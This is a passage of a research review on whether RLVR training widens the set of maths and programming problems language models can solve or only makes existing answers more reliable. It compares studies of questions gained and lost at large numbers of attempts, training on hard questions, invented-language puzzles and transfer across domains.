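Coverage is an average, so it can stay the same while the questions behind it change. Suppose a base model solves 70 of 100 questions within 256 attempts, and the trained model also solves 70. Training may have changed nothing, or it may have made 15 questions solvable and lost 15 others. *MATH-Beyond* (2025), a benchmark for testing whether training expands coverage, separates these cases by comparing the sets of questions that the two models solve. Questions that only the trained model solves are gains, and questions that only the base model solves are losses:

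change in coverage = (questions gained − questions lost) / all questions

A base model's lead at large k therefore shows only that losses outnumbered gains.

### Where new correct answers came from

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, followed individual questions through training for two pairs of models. One pair was Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO, which was trained from it. The other was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a SimpleRL model trained from it. Each pair answered 300 questions from GSM8K and 300 from DART-Math, another mathematics collection. For every question, the team recorded whether the model's default answer was correct and whether any of 200 sampled answers was correct. They used the same answer format, temperature and number of attempts for both models in a pair.

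Depending on the comparison, training corrected the default answers to between 11 and 68 questions. The base model had already solved each of these questions at least once in 200 attempts. Training also turned between 6 and 24 right default answers into wrong ones, so the net gains ranged from 1.7 to 14.7 points.

| Models, tested on DART-Math | Default answers correct | Coverage within 200 attempts |
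|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO | 55.0% → 69.7% | 96.0% → 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B → SimpleRL | 68.3% → 80.3% | 94.0% → 93.3% |

DAPO gave 44 more correct default answers than its base model but solved 40 fewer questions when given many attempts at each. In a check on 150 questions, raising the number of attempts from 200 to 400 did not close the gap. DAPO's coverage, the share of questions solved at least once, stayed at 85.3%, while the base model's rose from 95.3% to 96.0%.

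Most of the new default answers look like sharpening. Training corrected 85% to 92% of the questions that the base model got wrong by default but solved in more than 35% of its samples. It generally corrected a smaller share of the questions that the base model solved less often.

The finding that the base model could already produce every new answer is less surprising than it sounds. The 32B base model covered 96% of the DART-Math questions, so only 12 of the 300 could have counted as newly solvable. The count also includes only default answers. If training took a question from no successes in 200 attempts to one, the question would almost certainly be missing from the gains because its default answer would still be wrong.

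Part of the improvement depended on the prompt. Li and colleagues tested the trained model on questions that were within the base model's reach but that it got wrong by default. On GSM8K, the trained model answered 46.4% of these correctly with its own prompt and 19.2% with the base model's prompt. On DART-Math, the figures were 28.2% and 14.1%. With the base model's prompt, it therefore kept 41% of its new correct answers on GSM8K and 50% on DART-Math. The lost answers can't all be counted as format gains, because a model trained with one prompt may also reason less well with another.

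### Questions gained and lost within 256 attempts

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, looked for gains among questions the base model never solved. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes (epochs) through the MATH training set and tested saved versions with 256 attempts per question. The tests included 976 questions from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The base model solved 711 of them at least once and failed the other 265 every time.

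After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of the 265 questions that the base model could not. After 20 epochs, it solved only 38 of them and could no longer solve 152 of the 711 that the base model could, so coverage fell by 114 questions, or 11.7 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RLVR does make new questions solvable, but that larger losses hide the gains.

Chance can also move a question between no successes and at least one. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of solving each of 100 questions on any attempt, and is tested twice with 256 attempts per question. In each test, a question has about a 60% chance of no success and a 40% chance of at least one. On average, about 24 questions would go from no success in the first test to at least one in the second, and another 24 would do the reverse. These would look like gains and losses, although the model had not changed.

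Without any real change, gains and losses should be about equal, so chance can't explain 152 losses against 38 gains. The gains are less certain, because only 17 of the 38 questions were answered correctly more than once in 256 attempts, and only three were answered correctly five or more times.

Yuan and colleagues calculate how likely such results are if the success rate has not changed. If a question has c successes across both tests, the probability that all of them come in the later one is

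C(256, c) / C(512, c)

The probability that all of a question's successes fall in the later test by chance is 50% for one success and about 3% for five. Among 100 questions with five successes each, about three would therefore show this pattern by chance, so the three strongest gains are weak evidence too. The evidence for the losses is much stronger, because 32 of the lost questions had at least five correct answers before training.

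Drawing new samples is a more direct check. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compared two checkpoints of an RLVR run on 150 problems. The model solved 91 problems at step 50 and 58 at step 275. It had already solved all 58 at step 50. Given up to 2,048 new attempts per problem, the later checkpoint solved none of the 33 lost problems. It needed at most 64 attempts to solve each of 33 matched problems from the 58 it had kept. Bad luck in the first test therefore cannot explain the losses.

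Gains on individual questions can disappear when the models are sampled again. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RLVR models with the reasoning models they started from, using eight attempts per question. To cancel out chance, Yang took the trained model's score on questions that the base model always got wrong and subtracted the base model's score on questions that the trained model always got wrong. A question could count as always wrong only if all eight answers finished within the token limit. The net gain was at most 2.1 points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled them or read the solutions.

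### Training on questions at one success level

To find out which updates make a model gain or lose questions, Yuan and colleagues restricted which training questions could update the model during RLVR. The model still answered every question eight times, but each run used updates only from questions with a chosen number of correct answers: none, one, four or all eight.

They expected questions with no correct sampled answers to matter most for coverage. One correct answer in eight suggests a success rate of 12.5%, at which pass@256 is practically 100%. More training on that question can make the first attempt more reliable but can hardly raise coverage. They call this overtraining, because the update still concentrates the model on answers it already favours.

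Training only on questions for which no sampled answer was correct raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on questions with higher success rates tended to lower pass@256, with larger drops at higher success rates.

GRPO gets no signal from a question when every sampled answer is wrong, so Yuan and colleagues used a different update, which gives wrong answers a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average. This update makes the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers, including correct ones that the model has not yet sampled.

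The experiment does not show that the model learned only from questions it could not previously solve. Because each question was sampled only eight times, the zero-success group also contains many questions the model could already solve with more attempts. If the model has a 50% chance of solving a question at least once in 256 attempts, it will get eight wrong answers in eight attempts 97.9% of the time. The gain in coverage may therefore come partly from making very rare correct answers somewhat less rare.

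The same team then built a training method that gives the most weight to questions with few or no successes. On AIME 2025 it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three questions. On the three larger tests, coverage stayed within half a point of the base model's, while GRPO lost coverage on all four tests. The method therefore mainly prevented losses, and its first-attempt accuracy was somewhat lower than GRPO's on most of the tests. These results come from one run per method.

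Shorter training also prevented some of the losses. Between epochs 5 and 20 of the standard run, average first-attempt accuracy on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

### How rare correct answers disappear

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that the losses fall mainly on questions that the base model rarely solves. Zhou defines these as questions with a success rate below 10% but more than a 40% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, which requires a success rate of at least about 0.2%. Training samples only a few answers at a time, so it often misses the correct ones. If the success rate is p, the chance that a group of eight answers contains no correct one is (1 − p)⁸.

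| Success rate | Chance of no correct answer in eight |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 92.3% |
| 5% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 43.0% |

When all eight sampled answers to a question are wrong, GRPO neither reinforces them nor makes a rare correct answer more likely. Updates from other questions still change the same weights. If those updates make the correct answer even rarer before training samples it, training may never reinforce it.

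Zhou tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and with a modified version that first drew eight answers to each question from the base model. If none was correct, the modified version left out the reward for that question and penalised the model for moving away from the base model's answers. On Omni-MATH, GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1% but lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 68.3%. The modified version raised them to 29.0% and 73.0%. On a separate set of rarely solved questions, pass@256 fell by 39 points under GRPO and rose by about 2 under the modified version.

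These figures need independent replication. Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 rarely solved questions but only 201 questions overall, and does not explain how the overall loss can be smaller than the loss among rarely solved questions. The Omni-MATH averages for GRPO, which Zhou attributes to three new runs, are also identical to the scores Yue and colleagues published for step 150 of their own training.

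Failing to sample a correct answer during training also can't fully explain the losses, because these studies measured them on questions that were not in the training data. Any loss on those questions must come from what the model learned on other questions.

One possibility is that questions share solution strategies. Suppose a model chooses approach A 90% of the time and approach B 10% of the time on every question. Nine of ten questions need A, one needs B, and the right approach always succeeds. If training raises the use of A to 99.9%, first-attempt accuracy rises from 82% to about 90%. But the model's chance of solving the question that needs B within 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 23%.

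*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a general version of this trade-off. It assumes that training changes only how often a model uses a strategy, not how well the strategy works. Once strategies have become specialised, every update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some question. The theorem would not apply to training that also makes the model better at carrying out a strategy.

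Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found some direct evidence of a shift in strategies. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, they used a language model to classify the approaches in 16 answers to each of 240 questions, before and after RLVR on mathematics. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen samples are too few to show that those approaches were new to the model.

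### When easy questions dominate training

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer another reason why models improve little on hard questions. They argue that RLVR keeps a model close to what it learned in pretraining, so it improves fastest on questions that already suit it. In their experiments, easy questions also produced larger gradients, which determine how much each update changes the weights. Easy questions can therefore dominate the updates when a training set mixes easy and hard ones.

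They started from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and first ran RLVR on the MATH training set to measure how difficult each question was. After removing questions that the resulting model never solved, they sorted the rest by that model's accuracy on them and trained new models on either the easy or the hard ones. The table shows pass@128 after 512 steps.

| Training questions | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
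|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard questions barely raised accuracy on those questions, but it preserved coverage better than training on easy ones or on the full set. The increases over the base model are small and come from single runs, and a difference of 0.2 points on MATH-500 is one question. With a 3B Llama model, hard-only training still beat training on all questions, but coverage fell below the base model's on two of the three tests.

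When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only Qwen run to 2,048 steps, overall coverage fell because the model forgot easier questions, but coverage of questions that the base model had never solved kept rising. Some previously unsolved questions will look solvable by chance, but this should happen equally for any model tested on them. Training on the full set improved coverage of the same questions much less, so the difference between the two runs is better evidence of a real gain than the increase alone.

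This could explain why RLVR sometimes seems to expand coverage and sometimes to shrink it. If the base model already solves most questions on a test, training can make it lose many of them but add only a few, whereas the same training can produce a net gain on a test that the base model mostly fails.

Training on hard questions with GRPO helps only if the model can occasionally solve them. In a single run, Zhou removed the training questions that the base model got wrong in all eight samples, and pass@256 was 70.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary GRPO. This result need not contradict the benefit of hard questions, because Nguyen and colleagues had already excluded those that remained unsolved after RLVR.

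### Reinforcement learning before supervised fine-tuning

The starting model can also determine whether coverage appears to rise or fall. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. It then applied RLVR to a checkpoint either directly or after SFT on worked solutions to the same questions. Both methods raised pass@1 on GSM8K, but only direct RLVR raised pass@32.

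The researchers suggest that SFT had already shown the model how to solve the questions, so RLVR mostly refined what it had learned. SFT alone had greatly increased pass@32, and from 10 billion pretraining tokens onward, direct RLVR and the two-stage process ended at similar pass@32 scores. Largely because the starting points differed, RLVR seemed to add coverage when measured from the model before SFT and to lose a little when measured from the model after it.

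A rise in pass@32 is also weak evidence of expansion. If training raises a question's success rate from 1% to 10%, pass@32 rises from 28% to 97%, even though the base model would probably have solved the question within 256 attempts. The training also included a small format reward. The researchers tested the base checkpoints with eight worked examples and the trained models with none. This should have reduced the format gain, but it makes the comparison less direct.

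The benefit also depended on the random seed at some early checkpoints, and the main results use the favourable runs. In one unfavourable run at 4 billion tokens, pass@32 fell. On the harder MATH test, direct RLVR did worse than the two-stage process, though adding mathematical text to the pretraining data narrowed the gap.

Skipping SFT doesn't guarantee a gain in coverage. DAPO also started from a pretrained model, and its coverage fell by 13.3 points. Li and colleagues found a similar loss in an OLMo model, whose coverage within 64 attempts fell from 74.0% to 60.7% after RLVR on mathematics. Two related models whose training included SFT reached 82.0% and 85.3%.

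RLVR after SFT does not always reduce coverage. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27B model to write formal specifications of what programs should do, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. Within 256 attempts per problem, the final model solved 33 problems that the SFT model did not, and failed to solve one that the SFT model did.

### What could reconcile the results

The clearest disagreement is over whether training made unsolved questions solvable. Yuan and colleagues found that it did, while Li and colleagues found that all new answers were already within the base model's reach. Both can be true, because Li and colleagues counted questions whose default answer became correct, while Yuan and colleagues counted questions with at least one success in 256 attempts. The base models also differed in coverage, which left different amounts of room for gains.

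| Training run | Attempts | Coverage before → after | Questions gained and lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO on DART-Math, Li and colleagues | 200 | 96.0% → 82.7% | net loss of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three tests, Yuan and colleagues | 256 | 72.8% → 61.2% | 38 gained, 152 lost |
| Program specifications, *AuXSpec* | 256 | 85.7% → 96.3% | 33 gained, 1 lost |

The run with the lowest starting coverage still had a large net loss, so room for improvement alone does not predict the direction of change. Training data also affects it. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems, once with 5,000 coding problems added and once without. Coverage on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, moved in opposite directions in the two runs. A model trained only on mathematics may lose strategies that it needs for code, while training on the target task can strengthen them.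 That may help explain the result for program specifications, where the training and test tasks matched.

Token limits can also distort the comparison, as they did for DeepScaleR. Yang found that at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in first-attempt scores came from how often models finished their answers. With a longer limit, the base models solved many of the questions that had seemed to require training.

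The number of attempts affects even the largest gain. In *AuXSpec*, the trained model's lead narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the SFT model was still solving problems it had not solved before. A net gain of 32 problems is far too large to be due to chance, but some of the 33 may be problems that the SFT model solves once in 500 attempts. Identifying them would require sampling both models again on all 33.

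## Longer training and unseen kinds of task

The clearest gain in coverage so far came from *AuXSpec*, where training and testing used the same kind of task. In most of the mathematics comparisons, the base models already solved most questions within a few hundred attempts, which left few for training to add. Researchers looking for wider coverage have therefore trained for longer, or on tasks that the base model almost never solves. Others have tested whether gains carry over to material that was not in training, which can be new at three levels.

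| What is new in the test | What cannot explain a gain | What still could |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | answers memorised during RLVR | practice at that kind of question, format |
| The task family | a procedure that works only for the trained families | better component skills, format |
| The domain, such as law after training on mathematics | knowledge of the trained subject | general habits, such as finishing an answer and putting it where the extractor looks |

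None of the three shows expansion by itself, which still requires testing the base model over many attempts.

### New questions of a familiar kind

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much it matters that test questions are new. They ran GRPO on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, once with a benchmark's training questions and once with the test questions themselves. Both versions then took the test. These are the 7B results:

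| Benchmark | Before RLVR | Trained on the training set | Trained on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaleR problems | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

Reinforcement learning on the test questions gave almost no advantage over reinforcement learning on the training questions. Across both model sizes, the difference was between −0.8% and 1.1% of the test-trained model's score. With supervised fine-tuning, the difference was between 4.7% and 36%, but that comparison is weaker because every model fine-tuned on worked solutions to the training questions scored lower than it had before fine-tuning.

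Chen and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can no longer separate better training methods from worse ones. The result also means that using new questions to find the source of a gain guards against a problem that hardly arose in these runs. The models improved through something the training and test questions share, which could be a skill, a format or both. Format probably contributed on HeadQA, because the untrained 7B model scored below the untrained 3B model's 55.0%.

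In another experiment, the gain shrank as the test questions became less similar to the training data. The team trained on 2,000 closely related problems and tested on five sets of 80, sorted by how close their text was in meaning to the training problems. The 7B model gained 7.3 points on the nearest set and 1.3 on the fourth, and lost 2.5 on the farthest. That loss is only two questions, so it is weaker evidence than the steady decline across the sets.

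### Longer training on a mixture of tasks

The best-known case for expansion through longer training is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning; Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which started from the same distilled 1.5B model as DeepScaleR. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) write that the expansion occurred on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters from Reasoning Gym, a collection of tasks for RLVR.

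On competition mathematics, by contrast, Yang found that ProRL fell slightly behind its base model within 128 attempts. Both results can hold for the same model because the base model had much more room to improve on the puzzles than on mathematics. Whether ProRL expands coverage therefore depends on the task.

Training length also does not determine whether coverage rises or falls. When Yue and colleagues extended their own GRPO run on mathematics, coverage fell further. Sun and colleagues also point out that when the training set is large and mixed, it is hard to tell how a model found a new strategy or which part of the training led to it.

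### Tasks in an invented programming language

To avoid that problem, Sun and colleagues built DELTA, a collection of programming tasks that they could train models on one family at a time. Its most unfamiliar tasks come from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The original solutions existed only as images on old websites. The team invented a text language for the game and wrote new puzzles in it, so a model could not have learned the solutions in pretraining.

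The two basic operations in this language are to remove the colour at the front of the tape and choose the next step accordingly, and to add a colour to the end. In the HAS family, a program must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red (BRRR). It has to track how much of the sequence it has matched. If it has matched BR and the next colour is blue, that blue may start a new match, so the program should keep reading and count the blue as the first colour matched.

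The base model, an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, solved none of the HAS problems in 128 attempts each. After RLVR on 742 of them, it solved nearly all of the 100 test problems. The base model's 12,800 failed attempts on those 100 problems put its average success rate below about 0.023%. At that rate, it would solve at most about a fifth of them in 1,000 attempts each. RLVR therefore expanded the set of problems the model could solve, at any number of attempts used in the mathematics studies. However, the test problems were new questions from a family the model had trained on, not a new kind of task.

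The outcome depended on how the training rewarded incomplete solutions.

| Reward | Result on HAS |
|---|---|
| 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 | no progress |
| Share of tests passed | early progress that stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions |
| Share of tests passed at first, then pass or fail | under 1% complete solutions for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

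Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking, meaning abrupt improvement after a long period with little visible progress. The model probably received some useful signal during that period. Each step produced 768 programs, 16 for each of 48 problems, so even a 0.1% success rate would yield at least one complete solution in about half of the steps. GRPO strongly reinforces a single success among 16 attempts.

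These runs are consistent with the argument that a pass-or-fail reward teaches nothing when every attempt fails, as happened in the first row of the table. Partial credit avoided this problem by giving more reward to failures that were closer to working, and the pass-or-fail reward then made rare complete solutions common. Most mathematics runs reward only the final answer, so they have no equivalent of the partial-credit stage.

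Practice on related tasks could replace partial credit. After training on three basic Manufactoria families, the model practised either REGEX, where a tape must match a pattern, or COMPR, where the colours stand for binary digits and the program compares numbers. The two families were similarly difficult for the models tested. The model achieved nearly complete success on HAS after practising REGEX, but its score stayed low after practising COMPR.

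The method also has limits. On PREPEND, a harder family where the program must put colours at the front of the tape, partial credit never produced a complete solution. A run on REGEX improved suddenly but collapsed when training continued. But the sudden rise recurred on HAS with a different model, Nemotron-14B.

### Is a score of zero a format failure?

A base model that can solve an unfamiliar problem may still score zero because it cannot write a valid answer. The risk is high with an invented programming language, where one missing keyword makes a program fail every test. RLVR could then raise the score from 0% to nearly 100% by teaching the syntax.

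Sun and colleagues reduced this risk by putting the full rules of the language and a working example in every prompt. Their other experiments also count against a pure format explanation. The base model occasionally solved REGEX problems, which use the same language, so it could sometimes write valid programs. The run that practised COMPR is stronger evidence. It made little progress on HAS even after training on four families in the language, which gave it ample opportunity to learn the syntax.

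Syntax may still explain why the base score was exactly zero. In a failed attempt that the team published, the base model left out the keyword that every tape-reading step requires. Adding the keyword would not have fixed the program, because it rejected any tape that began with red, even if BRRR appeared later. The trained model's program for the same problem returned to an earlier step after a mismatch and kept searching. One example is not enough to tell how common each fault was. Repairing the syntax of the base model's programs and rerunning them would separate syntax errors from faulty logic, much as a lenient extractor separates formatting errors from wrong answers in mathematics.

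The objection also applies to ProRL's puzzles, where a base model could find the solution but be marked wrong because of its format. A low score on these puzzles would need the same check before it counted as evidence that the base model lacked the skill.

### Harder and combined problems

DELTA also tests transfer to task families absent from training. In both the training and test problems, the model writes a Python program that predicts where a ball will be after bouncing inside a polygon. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 6,000 basic problems from six families, each with one complication, such as a rotating container, gravity or several balls. The base model could already solve some of these, so a pass-or-fail reward was enough. After about 200 steps, the success rate jumped to around 70%.

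| Test problems | Solved after RLVR |
|---|---|
| Same families, same difficulty | 70–85% |
| Same families, one level harder | 50–75% |
| Same families, two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Same families, three levels harder | under 10% |
| Two complications at once | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that make the path repeat exactly | near zero |

The combined problems are held-out families, and the model had solved almost none of them before training. But a model that handles each of two complications 80% of the time would handle both 64% of the time if the two were independent. The score on combined problems is therefore close to what better component skills would produce without a separate skill at combining them. Sun and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a program can join two pieces of simulation code without a new idea. Tasks built from skills a model has already shown can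 test more directly whether training teaches it to combine them.

The problems with repeating paths required a new idea, and training did not help with them. The gains in DELTA therefore extended to problems with more parts or moderately harder settings that the learned code could still handle, but not to problems that needed a different approach.

### Subjects absent from training

Two studies from 2025 tested transfer across whole domains and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 released models with the models they started from, on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On average, reinforcement learning raised scores by 2.87 points in the domains used in training and lowered them by 3.19 points in other domains.

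A few models with extreme score changes strongly affect those averages. Five of the 18 models' scores changed by more than 20 points inside or outside their training domains. For the other 13, the average change was +1.5 points inside those domains and almost exactly zero outside them.

Some of the extreme scores seem to result from answers that the scoring code failed to extract. After training, one Llama model fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, a test of whether a table supports a statement, where guessing would score about 50%. The 7B Absolute Zero model gained 76 points on a set of simple programming problems because its starting model had scored 0.5%, while the smaller 3B starting model from the same family scored 67.3%. Lyu showed how much an extractor can distort gains on unfamiliar tests, and here it could have produced both false gains and false losses.

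Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained the distilled 1.5B model with GRPO on 40,000 problems from one domain at a time. Training on mathematics raised scores by 3.1 points in mathematics and lowered them by 1.8 points elsewhere. Code scores improved, but scores in knowledge-heavy subjects fell, mostly because of a drop from 52.0% to 44.7% on a finance benchmark. Of the other four knowledge benchmarks, two improved slightly, one hardly changed and one fell by 2.8 points.

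Between steps 100 and 1,200 of training on mathematics, the gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 to 4.7 points, while the loss in other domains grew from 0.3 to 1.5. A Llama model trained on the same mathematics gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 in other domains, so training on one domain does not always cause a loss in others.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found that reinforcement learning on mathematics transferred well and that supervised fine-tuning often did not. After comparing more than 20 released models, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways, once with supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a larger model and once with GRPO using only the answer key. The table gives the average of four benchmarks in each group.

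| Benchmarks | Before training | Fine-tuned on solutions | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Conversation, instructions and factual tasks | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The paper reports 60.0% for GRPO on other reasoning, but the four scores in that group average 51.0%. About two thirds of GRPO's gain in the group came from a multiple-choice planning test, on which the base model scored 10.7% and the GRPO model 65.4%. Fine-tuning raised the base model's score on the same test to 68.6%. Two very different kinds of training each added more than 50 points, which suggests that the base model had often failed to give a readable answer. In the last group, 60% of the GRPO gain came from a reading comprehension test, on which the base model had scored 10.0%.

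Format may also make fine-tuning look more harmful than it is. On a test of whether text contains invented facts, the model's score fell from 35.7% before training to 2.3% after. A model that had only forgotten how to judge such text should still get many answers right by guessing.

Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain outside mathematics by the relative gain in mathematics. This makes very low base scores dominate, since the rise from 10.7% to 65.4% counts as a gain of 511%. On other reasoning tasks, the measure is 79.6 for the GRPO model and 741.5 for a second fine-tuned model that improved far less in mathematics.

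Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. The models in *Breaking Barriers* could mostly follow instructions already, while Huan and colleagues began their controlled run with a purely pretrained model. Training that teaches such a model to answer clearly and stop can raise its scores in every subject. The same concern applies to *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025), which reports that SimpleRL models trained on mathematics improved on logic questions and ARC-Challenge. Lyu found that most of a related model's gain on ARC-Challenge was format gain.

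The studies also made different comparisons. Huan and colleagues mainly compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) supports their findings, using models trained both ways from the same base model on the same data. Hu and colleagues compared gains inside and outside the training domain. Reinforcement learning can preserve other abilities better than fine-tuning does, yet improve them much less than it improves the subject used for training.

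Both studies found that training on mathematics helped with code, where lucky guesses are rare. In Huan and colleagues' run, the LiveCodeBench score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% after GRPO and fell to 21.9% after fine-tuning. In Hu and colleagues' controlled run, the score rose from 17.5% to 20.3%. These gains are the best-supported evidence of transfer to a new domain in the two studies, but they are gains in first-attempt scores, so the trained models may only have become more reliable at writing programs that their base models could already write.

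## Synthetic tasks whose component skills are known

Sun and colleagues invented a programming language, so their model was very unlikely to have seen solutions to the puzzles before. But they could not list the skills it had picked up in pretraining and might be reusing. Other researchers have taught models the component skills themselves, or pretrained small models on data they generated. These researchers know what they taught, so they can build problems that combine the skills in ways absent from the training data, and anyone can check that data to confirm that a combination is new.

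In most of these studies, the base model had already been through SFT on the component skills before reinforcement learning began.

### Invented string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 short functions that each change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or doubling every letter. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_2, so a model cannot guess from the name what a function does. They trained the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in two stages:

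1. The model solved problems with a single function while the function's code was in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues kept correct solutions, removed the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples. It then had to remember what each function did.
2. The model practised with reinforcement learning on problems that gave only the names. These problems used one group of functions, and the test problems used another, so no test combination had appeared in training.

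A Level 3 problem nests three functions:

func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek")))

The innermost function runs first. Removing the vowels leaves "htk", doubling every letter gives "hhttkk", and alternating lower and upper case gives "hHtTkK". After the first stage alone, the model only changed the case of the original string and answered "hToEk". After reinforcement learning on single functions, it removed the vowels and changed the case but did not double the letters. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, it gave the right answer, although it had not been trained on problems with three functions.

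The scores followed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning on two-function problems raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% on Level 3 and from 1% to 15% on Level 4. Reinforcement learning on single functions brought Level 1 accuracy to about 90% but left Level 2 below 25% and Level 3 near zero.

Errors in applying individual functions cannot explain those low scores. If a model applies each function correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it should solve 0.9², or 81%, of two-function problems and 0.9³, or 73%, of three-function ones. Intermediate strings may be harder than those in Level 1 problems, but this is very unlikely to reduce accuracy from 73% to almost zero. The model needed something beyond the ability to apply each function, and it gained this by training on two-function problems.

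Supervised training on the same two-function problems raised Level 3 accuracy by less than one point. In repeated rounds, the model wrote solutions and Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned it on the correct ones. Reinforcement learning also used the model's own attempts, so access to better solutions cannot explain the difference. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes a similar contrast on another synthetic task, where fine-tuning on successful attempts produced many invalid shortcuts, while reinforcement learning concentrated on valid, reusable steps.

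Yuan and colleagues also compared the coverage of the trained model with that of the model from the first stage. On Levels 1 and 2, the trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found on mathematics. On harder levels the lead widened, and at Level 5 it rose from 4 points on the first attempt to about 25 points within 1,024 attempts, or roughly 64 of the 256 test problems. The same training run therefore looks like sharpening on easy problems and expansion on hard ones, and a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems could hide the expansion.

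### Was the ability missing or suppressed?

To see how the models failed, Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the models' answers to Level 3 problems. Before the second stage, the model ignored the nesting in more than half of its failures and misread it in more than a third. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, it never ignored the nesting and solved 28.1% of the problems. Most of its remaining errors came from applying a single function incorrectly.

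The first stage may have caused some of the original failures, because fine-tuning the model only on one-function problems could have taught it to stop after one function. Llama-3.1-8B was almost certainly trained on a lot of code with nested functions, so reinforcement learning may have restored a general ability that the fine-tuning had suppressed. A simple test would be to put a worked two-function example in the first-stage model's prompt. If that recovered much of the gain, the evidence that reinforcement learning taught a new skill would be weaker.

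The ability also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 95, 14 and 18 can make 99 as 95 + 18 − 14. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned some models on two-number puzzles, then ran reinforcement learning only on string problems.

| Skills taught by fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning on strings | Three-number puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
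| String functions and two-number puzzles | None | 17% |
| String functions and two-number puzzles | Single functions | 20% |
| String functions and two-number puzzles | One and two functions | 35% |
| String functions only | One and two functions | almost none |

The last row shows that practice in combining skills did not make up for lacking the skills themselves. The gain from 17% to 35% is an average over single attempts, so it could be sharpening. The gain is also consistent with the models having learned to stop too early, since two-number puzzles need only one operation.

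### Problems just beyond the pretraining range

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed the uncertainty about pretraining by training their own models from scratch. The models had 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the pretraining data was 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems.

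Each problem starts as a graph of quantities that depend on one another, and a program turns it into a story about a subject such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. Pretraining included only problems with 2 to 10 operations. In the tests, a program compared each step of the model's solution with the graph and accepted the solution only if every step and the final answer were correct, so lucky guesses could not inflate coverage, as they can on the AIME.

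Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

| Operations in the test problems | Base model within 128 attempts | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Solves nearly all | Pass@1 rises, but pass@128 does not, whichever range the training used |
| 11–14 | Solves some | Pass@128 rises after training on 11–14 operations |
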